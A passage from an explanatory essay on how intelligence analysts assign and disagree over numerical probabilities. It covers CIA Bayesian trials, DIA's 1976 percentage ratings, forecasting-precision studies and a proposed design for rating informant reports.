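Some of this is probably carelessness. About 19 percent of the participants gave a best estimate outside their own lowest and highest values, compared with about 5 percent of the responses in Wintle and colleagues' data. Commanders reading a report about their own camp would presumably pay more attention than an online panel. They might also have stronger views about the enemy, which could move their interpretations away from the analyst's number. The experiments on ranges used students and members of the public, so they didn't test either possibility.

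With the ICD 203 range in the sentence, 82 percent of readers' best estimates fell inside it, a clear improvement on 59 percent with the phrase alone and 64 percent with a separate list. The 82 percent figure is a reasonable guide to how well attentive readers can use a range when it is in the sentence.

All of these gains are in how well readers agree on what a rating means. The experimenters supplied the phrases and ranges, and participants never had to judge whether an attack was coming, so the results don't show whether analysts would agree on that judgment.

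## Do analysts with the same evidence give the same number, and give it twice?

On August 30, 1969, six senior CIA analysts, each from a different office, estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China in September. They answered in numbers, so nobody had to interpret a word like "likely". Their answers were 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 percent.

These figures have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the typical gap between two analysts was 35. Most of that spread comes from the one analyst who answered 85. Without that answer, the standard deviation is 9 points and the typical gap is 13. That is closer agreement than the captains reached in 1975 when they translated "fairly reliable" into a number. With only six analysts, these measures of spread are fairly uncertain.

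The six may also have been answering slightly different questions. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972), calls the event at different points an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a major offensive, a nuclear attack, and the outbreak of a war. An analyst could reasonably think a border war much more likely than a nuclear attack.

### Weighing events one at a time

The estimates were the first step in a trial of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Analysts estimate the probability of war only at the start. Each new event then multiplies the odds by a factor that the analyst has to judge, much as each draw multiplied them by a known factor in the experiment with poker chips:

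$$R = P \times L$$

$P$ is the odds of war before the event, and $R$ is the odds after it. $L$, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the event if war is coming, divided by its probability if war isn't coming.

Suppose the Soviet army goes a week without calling up reservists, and all the analysts think such a week has a 30 percent chance of happening before a war and a 90 percent chance otherwise. Then $L = 1/3$. An analyst who started at 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) drops to 1 to 12, or about 8 percent. One who started at 85 percent (17 to 3) drops to 17 to 9, or about 65 percent. They interpreted the evidence the same way but are still 58 points apart. After four such weeks, they would be at about 0.3 and 6.5 percent. So strong evidence can bring analysts' numbers together if they agree on what it means.

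The six analysts often disagreed about what the evidence meant. Before the trial, one would accuse another of ignoring crucial facts, and the other would reply that he had considered them all. Fisk notes that these arguments couldn't be settled because nobody had recorded what each analyst had considered. Each week during the trial, the analysts listed the events that had influenced them, and the organizers merged the lists. Some analysts then denied that certain events had happened, so everyone also estimated the probability that each event had occurred.

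All six analysts considered the same events from the merged list, but they weighed them differently. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking that September, the analyst who had started at 85 percent treated the visit as irrelevant to the risk of war, while another took it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

For five of the six analysts, the formula gave lower probabilities of war than their own weekly estimates, and for the sixth, who had started at 85 percent, it gave higher ones. The Soviet Union didn't attack, so the formula did better for those five. But any method that lowers the probability of war will look better if no war happens that month. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), pointed out that the status quo usually continues, so the CIA would have to run many such trials before one included a surprise.

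### How small differences multiply

Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* (1967) describes an earlier trial that replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The trial began with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. The evidence reduced these to 3 to 1 by mid-September and to even odds by the first week of October.

Some of the reports might have been false, so the trial also gave each piece of evidence a reliability rating $r$ between 0 and 1, which reduced its effect:

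$$R = P \times L^{r}$$

Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow counted slightly against the missiles, with $L = 1/1.2$ and $r = .8$. Cuban hints that the country would be much stronger by September counted in favor, with $L = 1.5$ and $r = .5$. The first multiplied the odds by .86 and the second by 1.22, so together they hardly changed the odds.

An analyst who rated the hints .9 for reliability would have multiplied the odds by 1.44. That is a small difference for one piece of evidence, but the formula multiplies such differences together. If a second analyst's multiplier were 20 percent higher on each of ten pieces of evidence, that analyst's final odds would be $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as high, enough to turn 3 to 1 against into 2 to 1 in favor. If the second analyst were higher on some pieces and lower on others, much of the difference would cancel out.

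Zlotnick recommended repeating the calculation with several sets of weights to see whether the conclusion changed. But he published only one weight for each piece of Cuban evidence, so the trial doesn't show how much several analysts would have differed. Critics objected that analysts were bound to disagree about the figures. Supporters replied that analysts disagreed just as much when they used words, and that the disagreement was no less serious for being hidden.

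Analysts could even disagree about whether a piece of evidence raised or lowered the odds. In 1962, President Kennedy warned publicly that the United States would take a grave view of missiles in Cuba. As Zlotnick pointed out, Kennedy presumably hoped the warning would deter Moscow, which is a reason to lower the odds that missiles were coming. Someone applying the formula mechanically might raise them instead, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give the warning if missiles were coming.

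Analysts' existing beliefs can also affect which reports they trust. When Cuban refugees claimed to have seen missiles near Havana, an analyst who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish would tend to doubt them, while an analyst who expected missiles would find the refugees more credible. Both could read the same reports and keep their original opinions. Prior beliefs can likewise lead two officers to grade the credibility of a report differently, whether they use a digit or a percentage.

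One person can also get two different numbers from the same evidence. In an experiment at the University of Michigan that Zlotnick describes, participants read about a developing crisis, judged how strongly each event pointed to war or peace, and estimated the overall odds. When their judgments of the events implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, or 95 percent, their overall estimates were typically about 2 to 1, or 67 percent. When their judgments implied 19 to 1 for peace, their overall estimates were around 6 to 1.

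### Hawks and doves

In the mid-1970s, the CIA's Office of Political Research used the Bayesian method in regular reports on the risk of war in several regions. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* (1976) describes the Middle East series. At the start, analysts generally put the probability of no major hostilities within 30 days between .70 and .95. They agreed that major hostilities were unlikely, but the probabilities they gave them generally ranged from 5 to 30 percent.

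For each report, the analysts submitted the evidence they considered relevant, and their submissions overlapped surprisingly little. A coordinator sent everyone the combined list, and each analyst rated the evidence independently. They could skip any item they thought irrelevant, and they often disagreed about which items were. So although they all had the same list, they weren't necessarily using the same evidence.

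The office also published a chart of the analysts' hunches on a related question, with a named line for each person. Analysts settled in as hawks, doves or something in between, and after that their lines tended to rise and fall together. They agreed on whether the danger was growing but not on how great it was. The 1975 captains similarly agreed on rank but not on level. Unlike the captains, each analyst seems to have kept to their own level over time. They could look up their last answer on the chart, which would make it easier to be consistent.

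Some analysts may have given numbers they didn't believe. The early reports named analysts on the calculated lines as well as on the chart of hunches, and a few analysts chose their probabilities to steer the result. Schweitzer writes that the office almost eliminated this by removing the names from the calculated lines and keeping them only on the chart of hunches.

### A problem with a known answer

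In the CIA trials, the analysts had different backgrounds and nobody knew the correct probabilities. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, removed both difficulties by giving 50 British analysts an invented problem in which all the evidence was numerical. The problem concerns a detained man from a region with four tribes, two hostile and two friendly. The analysts learn the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics are in each. For example, 90 percent of the Conda tribe are under 40, compared with 10 percent of the Acanda. They also learn which of the characteristics the man has, and are told to assume that all this information is true.

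To solve the problem, multiply together the probabilities of the man's 12 characteristics for each tribe, multiply the result by the tribe's share of the population, and scale the four answers so that they add up to 100 percent:

| Tribe | Side | Share of population | Members who fit the man's description, per million | Probability that he belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | Hostile | 5% | 9.3 | 8% |
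| Bango | Friendly | 20% | 4.1 | 15% |
| Conda | Hostile | 30% | 8.5 | 46% |
| Dengo | Friendly | 45% | 3.8 | 31% |

This assumes that the characteristics are independent within each tribe, which the problem didn't specify.

The analysts' answers were off by an average of 23 points per tribe, compared with 33 for random numbers. An analyst who ignored all 12 characteristics and copied the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by only about 10. The analysts also had trouble putting the tribes in order, with an average rank correlation below .30 between an analyst's order and the correct one.

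Individual analysts gave inconsistent answers even on a single page, where they had no verbal ratings to interpret and no time to forget what they had written. The man had to belong to one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. On average they added up to about 165, with a standard deviation of about 50 among analysts. Yet when the same analysts gave probabilities that the man was hostile or friendly, the two answers added up to about 97. For example, someone might give 40 percent to each of the two hostile tribes, then give only 50 percent to the man being hostile.

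Half of the analysts had just learned a standard technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and had to use it. They scored each piece of evidence from −2 to 2 for its consistency with each hypothesis, then added up only the negative scores. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it counted as the most likely. These analysts were slightly less accurate than the others, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The technique doesn't ensure that people consider base rates. As Dhami et al. (2019) point out, it can depart from Bayes' theorem when the hypotheses start with very unequal probabilities, as they did here.

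The scoring can even make people disagree when they share an opinion of the evidence. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who all think that five pieces of evidence count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. All of them give A a total of −5. For B, the first analyst scores all three pieces −2, for a total of −6. The second scores two of them −2 and one −1, for −5, and the third, who saves −2 for extreme cases, gives −3. The first analyst therefore ranks A as likelier, the second has a tie, and the third ranks B as likelier. (The paper's text accidentally swaps the first and third results.)

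### What averaging removes

Mandel and colleagues then tried to correct the answers statistically. They first adjusted each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent, changing them as little as possible. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 add up to 120, so each loses 5 points. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9.

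Averaging also reduces the error of random numbers, because it brings every tribe close to 25 percent, and answering 25 percent for each tribe is off by only about 13 points. So the smaller error doesn't prove that the analysts knew anything. The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that they did. As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the ranking came closer to the correct one, which didn't happen with random numbers. Individual analysts had evidently got part of the answer right, and averaging canceled some of their mistakes. The remaining 9 points of error came from mistakes the analysts shared.

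These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the analysts disagreed. If the adjusted answers for each tribe formed a bell curve around the group's average, an error of 15 points for individuals and 9 for the group implies a standard deviation of about 16. The typical gap between two analysts would then be about 23 points, close to the 22 points for the captains in 1975, who were translating verbal grades. So people can disagree this much even when there are no vague words to interpret. This doesn't show that numbers are useless, because the tribe problem is much harder than putting a probability on a C2.

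*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses with a technique based on Bayes' theorem. Neither technique made people more accurate or helped them deal with overlapping evidence, but adjusting and averaging their answers again produced large gains. This casts doubt on the CIA's idea that analysts would do better if they judged the evidence one piece at a time.

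The benefit of averaging is less clear for real forecasts. According to Mandel and colleagues, Stastny and Lehner found in 2018 that US analysts made substantially better forecasts in a classified prediction market than through conventional analysis. Mandel (2019) was skeptical that combining many people's judgments explained the advantage. The analysts could see the group's current estimate, so they may have learned from one another before anyone averaged their answers.

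### Asking the same question twice

Samet's captains typically changed their answers by 19 points when asked the same question two weeks later. Two recent sets of experiments, one by Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and Budescu (2023) and one by Kelly and colleagues, repeated the test with working analysts. The analysts estimated how likely information with a given pair of Admiralty grades was to be accurate. They answered in numbers, but the grades still had verbal labels, so they could also disagree about what the labels meant.

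In the 2025 experiments, analysts and members of the public rated six pairs of grades on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated them again later in the same sitting. Kelly and colleagues focus on average ratings and each person's consistency, but one of their comparisons hints at how much people differed from each other. On average, analysts favored E1 over A5 by only about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual differences. If those differences followed a bell curve, about 61 percent of analysts favored E1 and 39 percent favored A5. So analysts disagreed even about which grade ranked higher when the letter and the digit conflicted sharply.

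Changing the question could also reverse the order of the ratings. The same analysts rated A5 above E1 when asked how trustworthy the information was, rather than how likely it was to be accurate. If the only instruction on a form were to give "a rating from 0 to 100", two officers could disagree just because one was thinking of accuracy and the other of trust.

### One pair of answers, two scores

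The 2023 experiments suggested that an analyst's two answers tended to be farther apart when the grades clashed, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched, as in A1 or E5. But Kelly and colleagues found that this result depended on how the researchers measured inconsistency. The result seems plausible, because it's hard to judge an improbable story from a very reliable source.

Suppose an analyst rates A1 at 90 the first time and 95 the second. The earlier score was based on the absolute difference between the two answers. Here that is 5 points, or .05 of the scale. The newer score divides this difference by the higher answer or by 100 minus the lower answer, whichever is smaller:

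$$\frac{|90-95|}{\min(95,\ 100-90)} = \frac{5}{10} = .50$$

If the analyst had answered 50 and 55 instead, the difference would still be .05, but the newer score would be only $5/50 = .10$. One reason to treat the two cases differently is that going from 90 to 95 halves the chance that the information is false, while going from 50 to 55 reduces it by only a tenth.

People usually rate A1 close to 100 and E5 close to 0, so their two answers have less room to differ than they do for clashing grades, which people rate nearer the middle. The earlier score could therefore make people look more consistent about matching grades even if they were just as unsure of them as of clashing ones. With the newer score, the analysts in 2025 were least consistent about matching grades and most consistent about partly matching ones, such as A3. Members of the public were also more consistent about partly matching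 grades than about clashing ones. When Kelly and colleagues rescored the 2023 data, the average score was .30 for matching grades, .23 for clashing grades and .20 for partly matching grades.

The newer score has the opposite bias, though. Suppose an analyst's odds double between the first answer and the second. An answer of 50 percent rises to 67 percent, and an answer of 95 percent rises to 97.4 percent. The simple difference is 17 points in the middle of the scale and 2.4 near the end, which makes the analyst look far less consistent in the middle. The newer score makes the analyst look less consistent near the end, where it is .49, compared with .33 in the middle.

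A fairer test compares grades that people rate at about the same level. C3 is a matching grade, while A5 and E1 clash, but people tend to rate all three near the middle. In the 2023 data, the newer score averaged .16 for C3, .21 for A5 and .24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that clashing grades make people somewhat less consistent.

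Near the middle of the scale, scores of .16 to .24 correspond to differences of roughly 8 to 12 points. These are smaller than the captains' 19 points, but the captains' figure gives extra weight to large changes, and they had two weeks to forget their first answers. In the 2025 experiment, analysts who were inconsistent about one kind of pair also tended to be inconsistent about the others, with correlations from .28 to .51, so some people are evidently less consistent than others. Among members of the public, a test of whether people question their first intuition didn't significantly predict how consistent they were.

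### Error or different information?

Satopää and colleagues (2021) attribute forecasting error to bias, noise and limited information. The more information forecasters have, the more closely their numbers rise and fall with what happens, and the smaller their error.

In the tribe problem, everyone had the same information, so all of the disagreement was error. Some of it was noise that averaging could remove. People also produce noise when they change their ratings of the same grades without learning anything new.

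It is harder to tell whether the six CIA analysts disagreed because of information or noise. They came from different offices and may have known different things, especially before they merged their lists. Even afterwards, the analyst who took Kosygin's visit as a sign of peace might have known more about Soviet diplomacy than the one who ignored it. One month without a war isn't enough to tell which of them had better judgment. To separate information from noise, the CIA would have needed their estimates for many events, as Satopää and colleagues had from the forecasting tournaments.

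Two officers who read the same informant's report share most of their information, so their situation resembles the tribe problem more than the CIA analysts' did. None of these studies had a large group of analysts put probabilities on the same real reports, so we can only estimate how far apart the two officers would be. If each officer's own answer tends to shift by about 10 points, their answers will typically differ by at least that much even when they hold the same belief. Differences in how they weigh the evidence would widen the gap, which was typically about 23 points in the tribe problem. A reasonable guess is therefore that their ratings would differ by 10 to 25 points, and most of that difference would probably be error.

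## What happened when an agency printed percentages?

In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began printing percentages beside the judgments in some of its reports. Much of the pressure came from Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman, who disliked vague phrases such as "it is believed". Under Daniel Graham, who had once worked for Kent, DIA had already printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates and stuck to his vocabulary. Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director in May 1976, told Marchio decades later that he and Graham had still found the phrases frustrating. They thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

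During the trial, analysts attached two ratings to their judgments. A percentage, such as 30 or 90, gave the probability that the judgment was correct. A letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low. These letters were not Admiralty Code ratings. The ratings appeared in selected notices and appraisals and some estimates.

At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of the notices whether the ratings were useful, and 128 replied. Most favored the percentages. They felt more confident in the information and in DIA's judgment, and found that briefings based on the material had more credibility. They had little enthusiasm for the letters. They also thought expressions of uncertainty were most useful in reports on current events, less useful in estimates, and least useful in basic reference material.

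Only 17 percent of the readers replied, so the majority could have been as few as 65 people out of 750. Readers who cared about the percentages were probably more likely to answer. Greater confidence in a report is a benefit only if the report deserves it, and the survey measured what readers thought of the percentages, not whether they were accurate.

In July 1976, DIA decided to put percentages on all the major judgments in its notices and to drop the letters. This made the notices simpler, but readers could no longer tell a 50 percent based on good evidence from one that meant "no idea".

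DIA also arranged courses for analysts and their supervisors, partly to give them more "consistency in the use of expressions of uncertainty". A related course announced in 1977 covered probability, Bayesian analysis and decision trees. A CIA analyst who took it told Marchio that he found no support back at the office for using any of it in political analysis.

### How the practice faded

DIA kept printing percentages until at least August 1977, and probably in some form for another two years. Marchio couldn't find a definitive explanation in the archives for why it stopped, but he thinks the loss of the practice's sponsors was among the most important reasons. The White House committee that had pressed for better treatment of uncertainty closed in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson retired that August. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had doubted in 1975 that explicit statements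 of uncertainty "could be done or would be useful".

Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote notices at the time, told Marchio that the percentages "did not always work well". He blamed insufficient training in some cases, and the agency's failure to consistently track whether judgments had proved correct. Without that record, analysts couldn't find out how well calibrated they were.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who wrote or read estimates wanted numbers. A study of national estimates in April 1977, based on interviews with 97 people who wrote or read them, found little interest in numerical scales. A year later, a government survey found that some Defense Department readers specifically praised DIA's numbers. At least four national estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages for key judgments, but this was rare. Dhami describes an analysis of 379 declassified national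 estimates from 1964 to 1994, which found that only 4 percent contained any numerical expression of uncertainty.

Marchio describes no attempt to measure whether DIA's analysts agreed with one another, even though consistency was one of the aims of the training. Nobody could have measured agreement from the notices later, because a printed "70 percent" doesn't show what a second analyst would have written. DIA would have had to ask two analysts to rate the same judgment separately before they discussed it. The trial shows that an agency could print percentages for a few years and that some readers liked them. The trial's end isn't evidence that the numbers were inaccurate or inconsistent, because nobody seems to have checked.

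### False precision

Several analysts in the trial warned that percentages could convey to some readers "a degree of precision not justified by the data at hand". They also said that a judgment about the future could be no more than a hunch. False precision is still the main objection to numerical ratings. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided precise numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

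Canadian analysts had similar concerns, according to Dhami's summary of Barnes's 2015 study. They were reluctant to use numbers because they feared giving "a false sense of precision". They also found it hard to calculate a number for the kinds of events they dealt with, and worried that managers would use the numbers, which are easy to test, to evaluate their performance.

The fear of being tested is hard to reconcile with the fear of false precision, because managers who can score an analyst's numbers can also find out whether the precision is false. Brown and Shuford had counted scoring among the advantages of numbers for this reason. An analyst might reasonably fear a manager who draws conclusions from five forecasts, but that is an objection to misusing scores.

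The objection can also be about either the reader or the analyst. A reader may mistake "70 percent" for a measurement when it is only an analyst's opinion. Or the analyst may be unable to tell a 70 percent judgment from a 60 percent one, in which case the difference between the two numbers is meaningless even if the reader knows they are opinions.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested for both problems in survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers had made them feel falsely certain. But when participants estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating.

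Vague words can also mislead readers about how much an analyst knows. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean the odds were favorable. The general who wrote the report had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good". The 30 percent figure might have been off by 10 or 20 points and still given Kennedy a better idea of what his advisers thought.

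### What rounding throws away

It is harder to tell whether analysts can distinguish 60 percent from 70. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asked what the difference was "beyond greater conviction". Over many forecasts, 70 in every hundred rated at 70 percent should come true, compared with 60 in every hundred rated at 60 percent, and this can be checked.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how rounding affected the accuracy of 888,328 forecasts from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale into bands and moved each forecast to the middle of its band. With three equal bands, for example, forecasts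 of 70 and 95 percent both became 83 percent. They compared the squared-error penalties before and after rounding.

Rounding improves the forecasts of people who overstate their certainty, but worsens those of people whose fine distinctions are real. Suppose a forecaster says 95 percent about events that happen only 80 percent of the time. The average penalty is about .18, and rounding to 83 percent reduces it to .16. If those events happen 95 percent of the time, rounding raises the penalty from about .05 to .06.

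On the whole it hurt. These are the median increases in the penalty across questions:

| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | ICD 203's seven bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained, working in teams | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Top 2 percent ("superforecasters") | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

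Across all forecasters, penalties rose by an average of 31 percent with two bands and 12 percent with three. The superforecasters' increases look so large partly because their penalties started so small.

The two-band column represents reports that use only "we judge" or "we assess", which means that something is more likely than not. The three-band column represents high, moderate and low confidence when readers treat these as probabilities. Both lose a lot of information, but with the official US list, most forecasters lose less than 1 percent. This loss is consistent, as Friedman and colleagues emphasize, but very small. If analysts used the list faithfully and readers knew exactly what it meant, switching to percentages would improve accuracy only slightly.

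Neither condition holds very well. The calculation assumes that a reader takes "likely" to mean the middle of the official range, but many readers in the experiments on word lists did not. Analysts don't always use the list either. The US intelligence agencies printed the list in their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election but used none of its terms in the key judgments. They stated levels of confidence instead, so the three-band column may better show what a reader lost.

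The official list works better for superforecasters than seven equal bands because its bands are narrower near 0 and 100 percent. A forecast of 1 percent becomes about 3 percent on the official list but about 7 percent with equal bands, which is a serious distortion for someone who can recognize very unlikely events.

Most people are worse at this, and here the objection about false precision has some support. When the researchers rounded everyone's forecasts below about 14 percent or above 86 percent to seven equal bands, the average penalty rose by 3.4 percent but the median fell by 0.5 percent. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding improved both. This fits with the overconfidence in the 2017 experiments, since an analyst who writes 98 percent may well know no more than one who writes 93 percent.

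Friedman and colleagues also estimated the fewest bands into which each forecaster's estimates could be rounded without a detectable loss of accuracy. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. The researchers' regression implies only three or four for an otherwise average participant, fewer than the seven on the official list. That is probably too low, because small losses are hard to detect in someone who has made few forecasts. Still, it gives little support for asking every officer to choose between 71 and 72 percent. The forecasters could enter any whole percentage, but about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

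Once the researchers took accuracy into account, neither education nor skill with numbers predicted how many bands a forecaster could use. This is evidence against an objection some of Kent's "poets" might raise, that the findings apply only to mathematicians. Brief training in probability did seem to help.

The study has limits as evidence about intelligence ratings. The forecasters were volunteers, their questions had precise wording, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. They also judged future events rather than whether an informant's report was true. The researchers expect fine distinctions to be easier when the question is about the present, but had no data to test this. They also didn't randomly assign some forecasters to answer in words, so the study measures what rounding does to numbers people have already given, and can't show whether the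 same people would have thought differently in words.

### Disagreement and fine distinctions

In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The estimates reportedly ran from 35 to 95 percent (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Obama complained that these were "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and concluded that the odds were about 50/50 (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*).

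It is tempting to conclude that if advisers can be 60 points apart, the difference between one adviser's 60 and 70 percent must be meaningless. But this doesn't follow. Suppose two officers rate the same 400 reports, and each rates half of them 60 percent and half 70. The first officer knows the informants well, and the second knows the terrain. The reports later turn out as follows:

| | Second officer wrote 70% | Second officer wrote 60% |
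|---|---|---|
| First officer wrote 70% | 75 of 100 true | 65 of 100 true |
| First officer wrote 60% | 65 of 100 true | 55 of 100 true |

The officers disagree on half of the reports, as often as they would if they had tossed coins, and the correlation between their ratings is zero. Yet both are perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 reports that the first officer rated 70 percent, 140 were true, and of the 200 he rated 60 percent, 120 were true. The same goes for the second officer. If their service made them write "likely" for everything between 55 and 80 percent, it would lose the distinction each officer makes between 60 and 70 percent. It also couldn't combine their ratings to separate the reports that are 75 percent likely to be true from those that are 55 percent likely.

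Of course, officers can also disagree because one of them is guessing. Their disagreement alone won't reveal which one, so someone has to compare the ratings with what turned out to be true, and this takes a lot of ratings. If an officer's 60s and 70s really do come true 60 and 70 percent of the time, the expected gap of 10 points is twice its standard error only when

$$.10 = 2\sqrt{\frac{.60 \times .40}{n} + \frac{.70 \times .30}{n}},$$

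which gives $n = 180$ reports at each level. Few officers will ever have that many reports that someone can check. A service could pool the records of many officers, as Friedman and colleagues did with their forecasters, but it would then learn about officers in general rather than about any one of them.

An officer who gives different numbers on different days does weaken the distinction between 60 and 70, though it takes a great deal of inconsistency to destroy it. Suppose an officer's beliefs about a batch of reports have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that he typically shifts by 10 points when he rates the same report again. If the shifts are random, their variance on each occasion is $.10^2/2 = .005$, compared with $.20^2 = .04$ for the beliefs. On average, a difference of 10 points between two of his ratings then reflects a difference in belief of

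$$10 \times \frac{.04}{.04 + .005} \approx 9 \text{ points}.$$

With shifts of 19 points, like those of Samet's captains, it would still reflect a difference of about 7.

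## How should a numerical rating scheme be built?

*Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) proposed replacing the letter and the digit with one probability that the information is accurate, which the officer could state as a range. Instead of C2, an officer might write "70 percent" or "60 to 80 percent". Samet had recommended something similar in 1975. A single probability is easier to interpret than two grades, but the officers who write the ratings could disagree as much as before, so most of the design work concerns them.

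Irwin and Mandel argued that the existing methods hide the subjective part of an evaluation instead of guiding it, and they wanted flexible guidelines rather than one rigid procedure. *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how analysts should reason from human testimony, quotes questions from their paper: Did the source have access to the information? What does the source think we want to hear? How might the information have changed as it moved up the reporting chain? Two officers who work through the same questions can still reach different answers, but neither will have forgotten to consider whether the source had access.

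Allowing a range also gives officers a replacement for the 6, the grade for information they cannot judge. Writing "10 to 90 percent" makes an officer's ignorance clear in a way that "50 percent" doesn't. The form should still ask for a best estimate, because a commander with a threshold of 70 percent can't tell whether "60 to 80" meets it, and a range is harder to score. The form should also define the range, because one officer might use it for the lowest and highest reasonable estimates, and another for how far one more report could change his mind.

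### Keeping the source on record

Merging the grades for source reliability and information credibility hides how much the combined rating depends on trust in the source, which matters if an informant turns out to be a fabricator.

*From Unreliable Sources* treats the two grades as inputs to Bayes' theorem. Credibility is the probability of the claim before the report arrived, and reliability is how likely the report was if the claim is true. The officer also needs to know how likely the report was if the claim is false. In the earlier example of an informant who is right 80 percent of the time, a warning multiplies the odds of an attack by $.80/.20 = 4$. If attacks happen on one day in ten, the warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31 percent.

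Now suppose the officer sends only the 31 percent. One commander knows that the informant is good, so he multiplies the odds by 4 again and gets 16 to 9, or 64 percent. Another thinks that attacks are rare, so he multiplies by 1 to 9 again and gets 4 to 81, or about 5 percent. The first has counted the source twice, and the second has counted the base rate twice. Their estimates are now 59 points apart, although both read the same number correctly.

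A short record would prevent this. It could look like this, with invented entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Enemy ground troops will attack camp X on May 12 |
| Probability before this report | 10% |
| Effect of the report on the odds | Multiplies them by 4 (could be 2 to 8) |
| Probability now | 31% (18 to 47%) |
| How the source knows | Heard it from an enemy driver |

The last probability already includes everything above it, and the form should be labelled to make that clear. If the informant later proves to be a fabricator, an analyst can remove the report's effect by dividing the odds by 4, which returns the probability to 10 percent. The range also has a definite meaning here, because it comes from the officer's doubt about how much the report should count.

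A report's numerical rating shouldn't come mechanically from the informant's past record. *From Unreliable Sources* describes how an adversary could build up a source's record by feeding analysts a long series of true but trivial reports, then slip in one harmful lie. A service can use a reliability score as a starting point, but the officer has to ask whether the new report resembles the reports that score is based on.

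Analysts need the entry on how the source knows when the next report arrives. Suppose a second informant, just as good as the first, also warns of an attack on May 12. If the two learned of it independently, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64 percent. If the second only heard it from the first, the probability should stay at 31 percent. Two analysts who disagree only about where the second warning came from will therefore be 33 percentage points apart.

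Independent agreement is most convincing when the sources agree on something they were unlikely to guess. In the essay's example, two people each blurt out a seven-digit number they can't properly remember. If they name the same number without having communicated, and it isn't a familiar one such as a taxi company's, chance is a very poor explanation, because it would produce the match once in ten million times. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence. According to the essay, if analysts had traced the testimony about Iraq's weapons programs before the 2003 invasion, they would probably have found that much of it came from political organizations in the West and not from anything seen in Iraq.

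### Defining the claim and the date

*A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) is a guide to turning expert judgment into probabilities, produced by SRI International, a California research institute, for the US Defense Department's research agency. It recommends checking that an imaginary clairvoyant could answer each question without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails this test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which wheat, on which day, at which exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. The question would pass if it specified the closing price of 10,000 bushels at the Chicago exchange on June 30.

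"Two battalions will attack the camp at dawn" also fails, because it is unclear whether an attack by one battalion would count, or whether shelling would. A service could settle this by choosing a precise claim before anyone rates it, for instance that enemy ground troops will fire on or enter camp X at any time on May 12. Officers who had been rating different events would then rate the same one. This is probably the easiest remedy of all, since it takes one person a few minutes and the others don't have to change how they think.

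According to Staël von Holstein and Matheson, people often give similar probabilities for a major war whether the question covers the next month or the next year. But a steady risk of 2 percent a month means a risk of $1 - .98^{12} \approx 22$ percent over a year, and 10 percent a month means about 72 percent. They suggest asking about several periods of different lengths, so that people notice when their answers ignore the length of the period.

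Officers may also be making different assumptions. Suppose two officers both think there is a 60 percent chance of an attack if the ceasefire talks fail and a 10 percent chance if they succeed. One takes it for granted that the talks will fail and writes 60. The other thinks failure is only 30 percent likely and writes

$$.30 \times .60 + .70 \times .10 = .25.$$

The analysts agree about the enemy's plans but disagree about the talks. Asking them the three questions separately would reveal this, whereas a single probability from each would hide it.

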